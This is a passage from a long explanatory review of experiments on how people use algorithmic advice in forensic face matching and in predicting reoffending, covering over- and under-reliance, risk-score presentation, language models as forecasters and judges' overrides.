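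The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for a person taking its advice to beat it. If the algorithm is right about 97.6% of pairs, again with independent errors, there are 244 pairs that only the algorithm gets right and 18 that only the person does. Even a person who never gave up a right answer would have to accept the algorithm's advice on about 93% of those 244 pairs to beat it.

### Five experiments with accurate advice

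*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with volunteers recruited online in Britain. The researchers preregistered all five, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. Volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 equally difficult pairs with a computer's answer on the screen. The researchers instructed them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. Control groups saw the word "offline" instead of an answer, and their accuracy did not change.

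The answers came from a real algorithm that had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few pairs. In most of the experiments, these were the pairs closest to its threshold. The table covers the six groups that had an accurate system. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows what share of the gap between unaided people and the system was closed by the advice.

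| System's accuracy | Special feature | Unaided | With advice | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | None | 75.5% | 83.5% | 36% |
| 97.6% | Similarity score shown too | 76.2% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 92.9% | None | 76.6% | 84.0% | 45% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% | 37% |
| 90.5% | Wrong only on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 50% |
| 90.5% | Wrong only on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 47% |

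The gains over unaided matching ranged from 0.73 to 1.46 on a scale where 0.8 counts as large. Yet all six groups did significantly worse than the system alone. A person who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the system would close half the gap between their unaided accuracy and the system's, and no group did noticeably better than that.

A pair could in principle do much better. If two judges make independent errors, share how strong their evidence is and weigh it by its reliability, their joint sensitivity is the square root of *d′*₁² + *d′*₂². In the first group, the volunteers' unaided *d′* of 1.67 and the system's 3.96 would combine to 4.30, but the volunteers reached 2.34 with advice. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) compared the data from these experiments with a series of statistical models of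 collaboration. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the volunteers did about as well as some of the least efficient models predict.

Most of the loss came from under-reliance. With advice, volunteers in the first group got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got only two wrong. They must therefore have made at least 12 of their errors by rejecting a correct answer from the system. They overrode the system even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time, and at most one in eight of their overrides can have been correct.

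People also relied on the system too much. When it was wrong about a pair of faces, their accuracy on that pair fell by about 5 percentage points if the faces belonged to the same person and 15 points if they belonged to two different people. Being good at face matching did not protect them much, since their unaided ability was not significantly related to how much they gained from the advice.

### Mistakes that should have been obvious

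The group whose system was wrong only on easy pairs had the best chance of beating it. Unaided people had judged 96% of those pairs correctly on average. Carragher and Hancock predicted that the volunteers would correct the obvious mistakes and follow the system on everything else, including all the hard pairs.

When the system got easy pairs wrong, volunteers often failed to correct its mistakes, and their accuracy on those pairs fell. They also continued to reject correct advice. The system made eight errors in 84 pairs and the volunteers made about 14, so at least six of theirs came from overriding a right answer. Their gain in sensitivity did not differ significantly from that of the group whose system was wrong on hard pairs.

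Volunteers were better at recognising an inaccurate system than an individual wrong answer. Two further groups had a system that was right only 54.8% of the time. If they had followed it as readily as the others followed the accurate systems, without telling its right answers from its wrong ones, their accuracy would have fallen by 7 points or more. It fell by one point or less, even in the group that knew only that the system was right on "most" pairs. People may have noticed how often the system contradicted answers they were sure of. This would help them judge how much to trust it overall, but an officer who has rightly concluded that a system is excellent still has to work out which few of its answers are wrong.

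### Trusting people and the minority who beat the system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 Americans about their trust in automation before giving them advice from a face-matching system. Each participant judged 40 pairs of faces alone, then 40 with advice, which was wrong for two pairs. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the advice, but remained below the system's 95%.

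The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who did not. But they were worse at catching its mistakes, getting an average of 1.06 of the two wrongly labelled pairs right, compared with 1.33 for those who did not trust it. Without advice, both groups had got nearly 1.6 of two such pairs right. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, but a change of criterion would produce it, because people would accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

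Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between trust and accuracy with advice, but their ten questions measured attitudes to the use of AI. In the American experiment, the best predictor of improvement was trust in the system minus confidence in oneself. These measures can differ because someone can approve of AI in general and still think they are better than the system at matching faces.

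With advice, 74 of the 160 Americans did at least as well as the system. Of these, 37 matched it and 37 beat it, including 15 who made no errors. Unaided, the 74 had scored 86%, compared with 79% for everyone else. People who did well with advice also tended to trust the system more. This suggests that complementarity takes both skill and trust, because people need skill to catch the system's mistakes and trust to accept its correct answers.

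Of the 37 people who tied with the system, eight accepted every answer, and another eight corrected both of its mistakes but overruled two right answers. An employer who looked only at accuracy could not tell these two groups apart.

Some of the 37 who beat the system were probably lucky, because one extra right answer was enough to beat it. The experiment had no second round to test whether the same people could do it again. Their unaided accuracy was hardly higher than that of the people who tied with the system, so an agency could not have picked them out with an ordinary face matching test.

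Many participants seem to have expected to do worse with the system's help than the system would alone. They knew it was 95% accurate, and agreeing with its every answer would have guaranteed them the same accuracy, but on average they predicted that they would be right 81.5% of the time with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it.

### Stated accuracy and similarity scores

Vendors advertise accuracy rates, and an agency might hope that knowing the rate will help its reviewers rely on the software more sensibly. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this using the real mistakes of an algorithm that judged 93% of pairs of White and Arab men's faces correctly. The 94 participants, mostly students in Germany, judged one block of 48 pairs without advice and three blocks with it. The same algorithm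 gave the advice in all three, but participants believed there were three different algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy.

Accuracy was highest when the figure was unknown, but the three blocks with advice did not differ significantly. Carragher and Hancock likewise found that stating the true accuracy made no significant difference. An overall accuracy figure could at best improve trust, since it is the same for every pair and does not show which answers are wrong.

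In the German experiment, 30 of the 94 people were more accurate than the algorithm in the block without advice, and 30 were more accurate than it when they had advice labelled 95% accurate. The number of people who beat an algorithm is therefore weak evidence of how well they use its advice, unless researchers also count how many would have beaten it unaided.

A similarity score can help people spot which of an algorithm's answers may be wrong, because its mistakes tend to lie close to its threshold. In the experiment by Carragher and Hancock that added scores, volunteers knew that the system declared a match above 0.50. Its two mistakes had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and all of its right answers were further from the threshold. Someone who judged only those two pairs independently and followed the system on the rest would have got at least 82 of the 84 right. Volunteers averaged about 73,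 which was not significantly better than without the scores.

Kokje and colleagues also tried adding scores to the advice, in an experiment with 75 participants. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, entirely because people did better on pairs where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the scores didn't improve accuracy, even though most of them were again near the threshold. The scores also made participants more certain of their decisions.

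Scores may work differently when they replace the verdict. Mueller and colleagues showed 54 people a score and 56 only the word "match" or "mismatch". Those shown a score changed their confidence a lot when it was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. Those shown a verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, so they were overconfident when the algorithm's answer was least certain. The researchers recommend that users always see the score. But their system made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether the extra caution would have helped people catch them. Sensitivity was almost identical in the two groups.

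### When mismatches are rare

In most experiments, half of the pairs show two different people, whereas at a border nearly all travellers carry their own passports. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, without algorithmic advice, in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were.

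The same researchers then tested how people do when they are given the algorithm's advice. They recruited Londoners and assembled 160 pairs of men's faces that reflected the city's ethnic mix. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches (16 were), and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It was right about all 160 pairs, so anyone who always followed it would have had a perfect score, but none of the 110 participants got one.

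Participants may have overruled the algorithm because some of its answers looked wrong. A separate group of 111 people rated how alike the faces in each pair were. For pairs showing the same man, their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.54 with the algorithm's scores. Two photos of a man taken in different light or at different ages can look like different men to a person and still get a high score from the algorithm.

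The advice improved sensitivity, but participants who saw only verdicts also became more inclined to answer "match". This shift appeared within the first 40 pairs, and it was smaller and slower among participants who saw scores. Answering "match" more often can raise accuracy when most pairs match, but it also lets more impostors through.

Kokje and colleagues compared blocks in which 50%, 10% and 5% of pairs were mismatches, without telling their 78 participants the proportions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants were again biased towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The comparison is weak because each block had only 40 pairs. The 5% block therefore contained two mismatches, one of them with wrong advice, so the result depends heavily on which two pairs the researchers used.

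### Little time and hard faces

Passport officers often have less than a minute for each traveller. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice that was 92.3% accurate and then gave a final answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%.

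Advice helped most after two seconds, when people changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. This was partly because hurried first answers were worse and so conflicted with the system more often. Time pressure did not significantly increase the acceptance of wrong advice, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, too few to rule out such an effect.

The paper's counts imply that when participants disagreed with the system, they adopted its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, so they were very poor at telling good advice from bad. The faces had already disappeared when the advice arrived, so participants could not look at them again. An officer who can still see both photographs might do better.

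Participants relied on the system most when they were least sure of themselves, which is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Here it was a poor guide. Participants' first answers were correct 74% of the time when they were "definitely" sure and 57% when they were guessing. When they were "definitely" sure and the system disagreed, they were right in at most one case in five, yet they switched to the system's correct answer in only about a quarter of these disagreements.

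Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the advice. They recruited 320 people in five European countries, in groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs, 24 of which showed the same person twice, and could revise each answer after seeing the machine's answer. The table gives average accuracy before and after the advice.

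| Machine's accuracy | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On ordinary pairs, people largely ignored the machine that was nearly always wrong, and they rated the more accurate machines as more useful. On hard pairs, the same machine lowered their accuracy by 16 points, more than twice as much as the best machine raised it, and they rated all the machines as about equally useful. So people can fail to recognise a bad adviser when faces are hard to match.

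With 20 people in each group, the results fit a simple account: on hard pairs, people follow right and wrong advice about equally. Accuracy fell 16 points with the bad machine and rose 7 with the good one, but this does not necessarily mean that wrong advice persuades more than right advice, which is the condition for a person with advice doing worse than both the person and the machine alone. The bad machine also had more opportunities to change people's answers. If errors were independent, it contradicted a right answer on about 51 hard pairs in 100, while the good machine contradicted a wrong one on about 40. The 50% machine gave equal amounts of right and wrong advice, and accuracy on hard pairs barely changed.

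In another condition, the machine began at 95% accuracy, dropped to 50% and ended at 5%. On ordinary pairs, people who did not know about the changes lost 4 points of accuracy. Those who were notified of each change, but not told whether the new machine was better or worse, lost 1. The groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, but an agency that updates its software could easily notify its staff as a precaution.

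### Volunteers and professionals

Most of these participants were online volunteers who earned a few pounds and whose mistakes harmed nobody. An examiner whose answer could put someone in jail has a stronger reason to compare the faces carefully and to question the algorithm's advice before agreeing with it. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite early evidence that incentives reduce over-reliance.

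Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the results. Most of the experiments excluded people who failed attention checks, such as a pair showing Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues promised a 30% bonus to anyone who got more than 24 of the 30 pairs right, but even with the best machine, people averaged 80% on ordinary pairs and 65% on hard ones. Careless people could also have finished quickly by copying the machine's answers, which would have brought them up to its accuracy.

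A job in face matching doesn't guarantee skill either. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Mueller and colleagues mention a study in which German passport officers did outperform novices, but the longer officers had been in the job, the worse they tended to do.

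Some of these officers use software in their daily work. In one experiment, passport staff and students looked for a person in lists of eight candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large database. Both groups made errors on more than half of the lists, although the staff used the system in their jobs. Specialist facial examiners, who have far more training, did about 20 percentage points better.

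The objection is therefore strongest for those specialists. The best examiners are about as accurate as good algorithms, so they have more chances to correctly override the advice than a volunteer who is right 75% of the time. But studies of their accuracy do not measure how well they tell right advice from wrong, and the experiments on trust, stated accuracy and time pressure did not include them.

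Experience with the software could also change how professionals treat it. In the American experiment on trust, 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted the system said after 40 pairs that it had helped them, and average trust rose slightly. Years of mostly correct answers might raise trust much further. An experienced officer might then come closer to the system's accuracy than the volunteers did, but catch fewer of its mistakes.

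## Predicting reoffending in experiments, with and without a risk score

In most face matching experiments, the algorithm was far more accurate than the people it advised. People and risk scores are much closer in accuracy when predicting who will reoffend, and one well-known experiment found hardly any difference.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of past adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%.

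One reason for the near tie is that a very simple rule captures most of what anyone can predict from these records. *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's summary of the study, reports that a defendant's age and number of prior convictions were enough to match COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) objected that Dressel and Farid were wrong to say COMPAS uses 137 inputs, because it doesn't use most of these to predict risk. It also complained that they had no independent sample to test their results on.

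*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) partly answers the second complaint. The researchers fitted a formula using only age and number of past adult crimes to the other 6,214 defendants in the data, and tested it on Dressel and Farid's 1,000. The AUC was 0.72, near the top of the range for established pretrial tools, although all the defendants came from one county. The formula relies mostly on a pattern people can notice for themselves, that young people with long records are the most likely to be arrested again.

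### Feedback and rare outcomes

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's experiment had made the task easier than it is in court. Participants were told after each answer whether it was right. Almost half of the defendants had reoffended, so participants did not have to predict a rare outcome. The descriptions also contained only a few facts, all of them useful.

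Lin and colleagues varied each of these conditions with 645 new participants, who made 50 predictions each. Participants gave a probability, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction of arrest. The table shows accuracy for the same 1,000 defendants, first for predicting any new arrest and then for predicting an arrest for a violent crime.

| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
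|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everybody | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that result a likely artefact of the feedback, but people who got no feedback were only two points less accurate on the same task. The balanced base rate and the short list of useful facts probably helped the original participants more than the feedback did.

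The largest gap in accuracy, 60% for people against 89% for COMPAS, comes from people who predicted violent arrests without feedback. The rarity of violent arrests made 89% easy to reach, since always answering "no" would have been as accurate. That rarity left people's accuracy roughly unchanged, because someone who is right about 62% of reoffenders and 62% of everybody else will be 62% accurate at any base rate.

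Participants predicted violence far too often. They were wrong about 40 defendants in every 100. Only 11 in 100 were later arrested for a violent offence, so at least 29 of the 40 errors were false alarms. The problem is mainly one of criterion, the threshold for predicting violence, and the 29-point gap is almost no evidence of whether people or COMPAS are better at telling violent reoffenders from others.

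The researchers had repeatedly told participants how rare violent arrests were, with little effect. Feedback on individual cases worked much better, because people who kept seeing that their "yes" was wrong learned to say it less often. Even so, their 83% was still below what they would have scored by always saying "no". (It covers only the last ten of their 50 answers, after most of the learning.)

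Psychologists call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is quick and clear, and "wicked" when outcomes arrive late or never. Judges usually work in a wicked environment. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' own estimates of risk and later tell the judges what happened. This might correct a tendency to overestimate risk, but the researchers expect that improving judges' ability to rank defendants by risk would be harder.

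### More facts help formulas more than people

Ranking defendants by risk is a fairer test when the outcome is rare, because always answering "no" does no better than chance. People without feedback ranked defendants less accurately than COMPAS did, so the tool had a real advantage, though a smaller one than the gap between 60% and 89% accuracy suggests.

The advantage grew when participants had more information about each person. Lin and colleagues also used records from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk tool that covers factors such as employment, friends and drug use. Some participants saw only a person's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others read a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as that the person "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work".

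With the short descriptions, people ranked the risk of reoffending about as well as a formula using the same facts. The longer descriptions made the formulas more accurate but hardly changed how well people did. The table shows the percentage of actual reoffenders who were in the half of the group rated most risky, when everyone had the longer descriptions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who rated the risk | 311 people under supervision | 1,954 people on probation |
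|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| The researchers' own formula | 66% | 80% |

A formula can give a drinking problem the same small weight in every case, whereas a reader has to weigh it against nine other sentences of text each time. The extra facts seem to have been little help to readers who could not do this consistently.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in these experiments see only relevant and consistent facts, whereas a judge also sees police reports, victim statements and the defendant's demeanour. Much of this extra information could mislead the judge, but some of it may be useful and unavailable to the tool. Experiments that use short descriptions cannot measure how much it helps.

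### Advice that changed few answers

If people cannot weigh ten facts well, a risk score based on those facts should help. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) tested this with 103 Americans, about three-quarters of whom had served on a jury. For each of 50 cases from Dressel and Farid, participants gave an answer, saw a computer's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers built the prediction tool themselves and correctly told participants that it was right 68% of the time.

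Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, though copying the tool would have given them 68%.

The paper's counts suggest that participants could not tell good advice from bad. They initially disagreed with the tool 1,458 times, and the tool was right in about 930 of those cases. They switched to its answer in 340 of the 1,458 (23%). If they had chosen those 340 at random, they would have gained about 94 right answers overall. In another 50 cases, they abandoned an answer that the tool agreed with, which at random would have lost them about 20 right answers. The net gain of 74 is 1.4 percentage points, the same as their actual improvement.

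In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice that predicted reoffending was at least as persuasive as advice that predicted no reoffending, relative to how often participants initially disagreed with it. Participants disagreed with predictions of reoffending 309 times before seeing them and 229 times afterwards, a fall of 26%. Disagreements with predictions of no reoffending fell from 1,149 to 939, or 18%. The researchers conclude that predictions of no reoffending had the stronger effect because twice as many changes went in that direction, but those predictions also contradicted far more of the participants' initial answers.

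In a second study, the researchers told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not change how often they followed the tool's advice, even when the tool was mostly right in the early cases. A third study paid participants, with about 20 people in each paid group. The changes in the table are calculated from the paper's regression.

| Payment | Predictions changed after advice | Accuracy with advice |
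|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic fee | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| For being right | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| For being right, with false positives costing most | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| For being right, with false negatives costing most | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| For following advice, with a large reward for good overrides | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| For following advice, with a large penalty for bad overrides | 15.5% | 64.5% |

Paying people for correct answers did not make them use the tool more. They gained 20 pence for each right answer and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, so copying the tool would have earned a bonus of £3.60, while an accuracy of 59.6% was worth about £1.92. Participants presumably thought they could do better on their own.

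Paying participants to follow the advice roughly doubled how often they changed their answers. In the last group, agreeing with the tool earned 10 pence whether or not the tool was right. A correct override earned 20 pence and a wrong one cost 50, so overriding was worthwhile only for someone at least 86% sure of being right. In the group with the large reward, a correct override earned 50 pence and a wrong one cost 20, which lowered the threshold to 43%. The two groups changed their answers about equally often, so they may have reacted more to the idea of being paid to agree than to the amounts.

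The last group was the most accurate, though with 20 people the difference could be due to chance. An agency that rewarded staff for following the tool would bring their accuracy closer to the tool's 68%, but it would also discourage them from looking for the tool's mistakes.

### Six ways of showing a score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested whether people make better use of a score when they see it in another form. They compared six conditions in an experiment with 1,156 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 40 released defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. The risk tool's AUC was 0.66, similar to that of tools used in real courts.

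The researchers scored each estimate with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 |
| A risk score | 0.774 |
| A risk score already filled in as their answer | Not significantly different from 0.774 |
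| A risk score with an explanation | Not significantly different from 0.774 |
| A risk score after giving a first estimate | 0.782 |
| A risk score, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 |

Every group that saw a score did better than unaided people, except the group that also got feedback. All of these groups did worse than the tool. In a parallel experiment on predicting whether borrowers would repay their loans, the conditions ranked in nearly the same order.

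Someone who answered 50% for every defendant would score exactly 0.750, which is what people averaged without advice. About 32% of the defendants missed court or were arrested, so answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the best group with advice. Much of the benefit of advice may therefore have come from learning how common the outcome was, and less from learning which defendants were risky.

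Results from the group that gave a first estimate fit this idea. These participants averaged 0.772 before they saw the score for a case, well above the 0.750 of people who never saw a score. They had evidently learned something from earlier cases, and their first estimates improved as they went along.

Feedback made participants less accurate, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. After learning the first outcome, many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to predict the outcome instead of estimating its probability. For a defendant with a 30% risk, an estimate of 30% earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 0.70. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, both estimates would have counted as "no", so feedback can improve yes-or-no predictions and still make people worse at estimating risk.

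Green and Chen judged the results by three principles:

- **Accuracy.** People should predict better with the algorithm than without it.
- **Reliability.** People should know how accurate they and the algorithm are, and rely on it accordingly.
- **Fairness.** People should use the algorithm without bias by race, sex or similar traits.

Participants reliably met only the first requirement. On the second, their confidence did not rise with their accuracy, and their opinion of the tool did not rise with its accuracy on their cases. In three of the five conditions with a score, they relied on it slightly less when its estimates were better. They failed the third requirement because they responded to the score differently for Black and White defendants.

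The second principle was very hard to meet here. Most participants never learned any outcomes, so they could not tell how well the tool had done on their 40 cases. They also saw only the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. To know when to distrust the tool's estimate, they would have needed other information about the defendant.

### Students and professionals

People with experience of offenders might use a risk score better than online workers, who have none. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested 393 online workers, 25 students and practitioners of data science, and 29 people with a background in criminology, psychology or social work. Some of the last group used risk tools in their work for the Catalan justice department.

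Participants read 23 facts about each of 11 released prisoners and estimated the chance of a new violent offence. Most then saw an estimate from a statistical version of the department's tool and could revise their own. The table gives the average AUC for participants who used a probability scale. The tool's AUC on these cases was 0.75.

| Group | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
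| Data science students | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Criminology students | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Criminology, psychology and social work professionals | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The professionals in the last row gained the most, and after advice they ranked the cases slightly better than the tool. This is the closest these experiments come to complementarity, but the evidence is weak. Only 3 of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, so there were only 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender to rank. The professionals' lead over the tool is about half a pair each. There were only four criminology students across both versions of the scale.

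The gain among online workers may also be smaller than it looks. A control group of 17 workers who never expected advice had an AUC of 0.65, almost as high as the 0.67 the others reached with advice. Portela and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into their first answer when they know help is coming. If so, studies that measure the benefit of advice against that first answer overestimate the benefit. The professionals' first answers were no better than the control group's, so their experience did not show in their unaided predictions.

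Participants with a background in criminology, psychology or social work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. Some in the first group wrongly believed that the advice came from the tool they used at work, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

In discussions afterwards, professionals said they sometimes adjust one item in the real tool to compensate for another, so that the final score matches what they already think of the prisoner. A score produced that way contains the professional's own opinion, so its agreement with that opinion is weak evidence that either is right. Experiments don't capture these adjustments because the researchers supply the facts.

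### Why this differs from face matching

The experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and by Carragher and Hancock had a similar design, so the table compares their results. The face matching figures come from the first group in Carragher and Hancock's study.

| | Face matching | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| People with advice | 83.5% | 61.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 97.6% | 68% |
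| Share of the gap closed by advice | 36% | 18% |
| Cases only the algorithm got right, for each case only the person got right | About 13 | About 1.8 |

The last row assumes independent errors for face matching and comes from the actual disagreements for reoffending. Its values determine how easily advice can lower or raise people's accuracy. In face matching, wrong advice would have to be about 13 times as persuasive as right advice to push people below their unaided accuracy. For reoffending, 1.8 times would be enough. It should also be easier to beat the tool at predicting reoffending, because a person would have to reject wrong advice only 1.8 times as often as right advice, for example 90% of the time against 49%.

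The participants did neither, because they followed right and wrong advice at about the same rate. The gap was only eight points to begin with, so even following the advice every time would have gained them little.

A bad forecast is also harder to spot than a bad match. Someone who examines the faces carefully may notice a false match, but a forecast often fails without anyone having made a mistake. If a tool predicts "no" for ten people who each have a 30% chance of reoffending, about three of them will reoffend, and nothing in the descriptions shows which three.

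Training is harder for the same reason. A police force can test its reviewers on photographs of known people and give them the answers the same afternoon. A court must wait two years for the outcome of a forecast, and one outcome is little evidence of whether a 30% estimate was reasonable. This may be why participants trusted their own judgement so much, since nothing in the task showed them that the tool was better.

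The tools are also unlikely to become much more accurate while they use the same few facts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which 531 people predicted rearrests in Pennsylvania. The researchers' tool was 67% accurate on the cases analysed, about as accurate as the tools used for Broward County.

### Language models as forecasters

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested three large language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, on Dressel and Farid's questions, using the same descriptions that people had read. All three predicted reoffending too often, and none was more accurate than the majority vote of the online workers. The best model came close to COMPAS, but only when the prompt included the defendant's race.

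The models' answers matched the workers' majority vote in 83% to 87% of cases, but matched COMPAS in 60% to 67%. The workers and COMPAS agreed in 69%. These figures suggest that a language model would be a poor adviser even if it were as accurate as COMPAS. Suppose a person and an adviser are equally accurate, and the person always knows which of them is right. The person would gain 7.5 percentage points in accuracy from an adviser who disagreed with them in 15% of cases, and 15.5 points from one who disagreed in 31%.

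Mallari and colleagues also gave the models advice by adding the COMPAS score or the workers' verdict to the prompt. Accuracy improved, and the COMPAS score helped more, as one would expect if the models already tended to answer as the workers did. But adding an irrelevant photograph also changed the predictions, even when it was a blank placeholder.

Later tests have been no more encouraging. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) tested four small or older commercial models on 100 cases, with three styles of prompt, and reports accuracy ranging from 34% to 71%. The counts behind the 71% figure show that the models gave the same answer in every case. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to what the recorded facts about defendants already explained. In that data, however, the recorded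 facts, including past offences, predicted very little themselves.

These studies had the models make forecasts themselves, not advise people. Newer models reason much better, but they still cannot recover information that a description of five facts leaves out. Language models may be more useful for reading material that risk scores ignore. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used them to measure behaviour from written exchanges between residents of low-security correctional facilities. The measures helped predict who would reoffend, whereas the facilities' ordinary records were of little help.

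## Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges often know more about a defendant than the volunteers in these experiments did. Courts let judges override risk scores partly in the hope that they will use this extra knowledge to correct the tool's errors.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the influences on a judge's forecast into recorded facts, private information and noise. Both the judge and the tool have the recorded facts, such as age and past arrests. Private information, which might include a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, also bears on the risk but is missing from the tool's data. Noise, such as the judge's tiredness, sways the judge but has little to do with what the defendant will do.

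Judges can improve on a risk score by overruling it when they have relevant information the tool lacks, but overrides based on noise will usually make the decision worse. A judge could in principle also beat a crude tool by weighing the recorded facts better, but volunteers who had the same facts as a formula at best matched it. Judges can have trouble telling useful information from noise, and a defendant's manner in court may seem revealing when it isn't.

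Judges may also ignore much of the information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described most participants' bail decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether overrides help, a researcher must know what would have happened without them. But the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, since only released defendants can reoffend. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

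Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and 40 of them would reoffend if released. For 50 of the 100, the police report describes threats against a witness. The judge reads the reports and jails those 50.

| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Reoffending that a researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats, released | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Threats, jailed | 50 | 30 | Unknown |

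A researcher who has the scores but not the police reports sees that 20% of the released defendants reoffended. If the researcher assumes that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, he or she will conclude that only 10 of the 50 would have reoffended. The judge jailed three-quarters of the defendants who would have reoffended, but will seem to have jailed people at random. A simulation in which an algorithm released the 50 jailed defendants would predict 10 new offences instead of 30. The tool would also seem to overestimate risk, because it gave everyone a 40% risk and only 20% of the released defendants reoffended.

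When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate how many jailed defendants would have reoffended if released. Suppose one judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and jails the rest, and 10 of those released reoffend. A very lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases them all, and 40 reoffend. Since chance decided which judge each defendant got, about 40 of the first judge's defendants would also have reoffended if all had been released. Ten of the 50 released did reoffend, so about 30 of the 50 jailed would have. Real judges do not release everybody, but researchers can estimate what would happen if one did from how reoffending changes between stricter and more lenient judges.

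Judges have aims besides accurate forecasting, so a release doesn't show that the judge thought the risk was low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Bail decisions are easier to study than sentencing decisions because, in some places, the law requires judges to consider only what the defendant would do if released.

### A simulation with New York defendants

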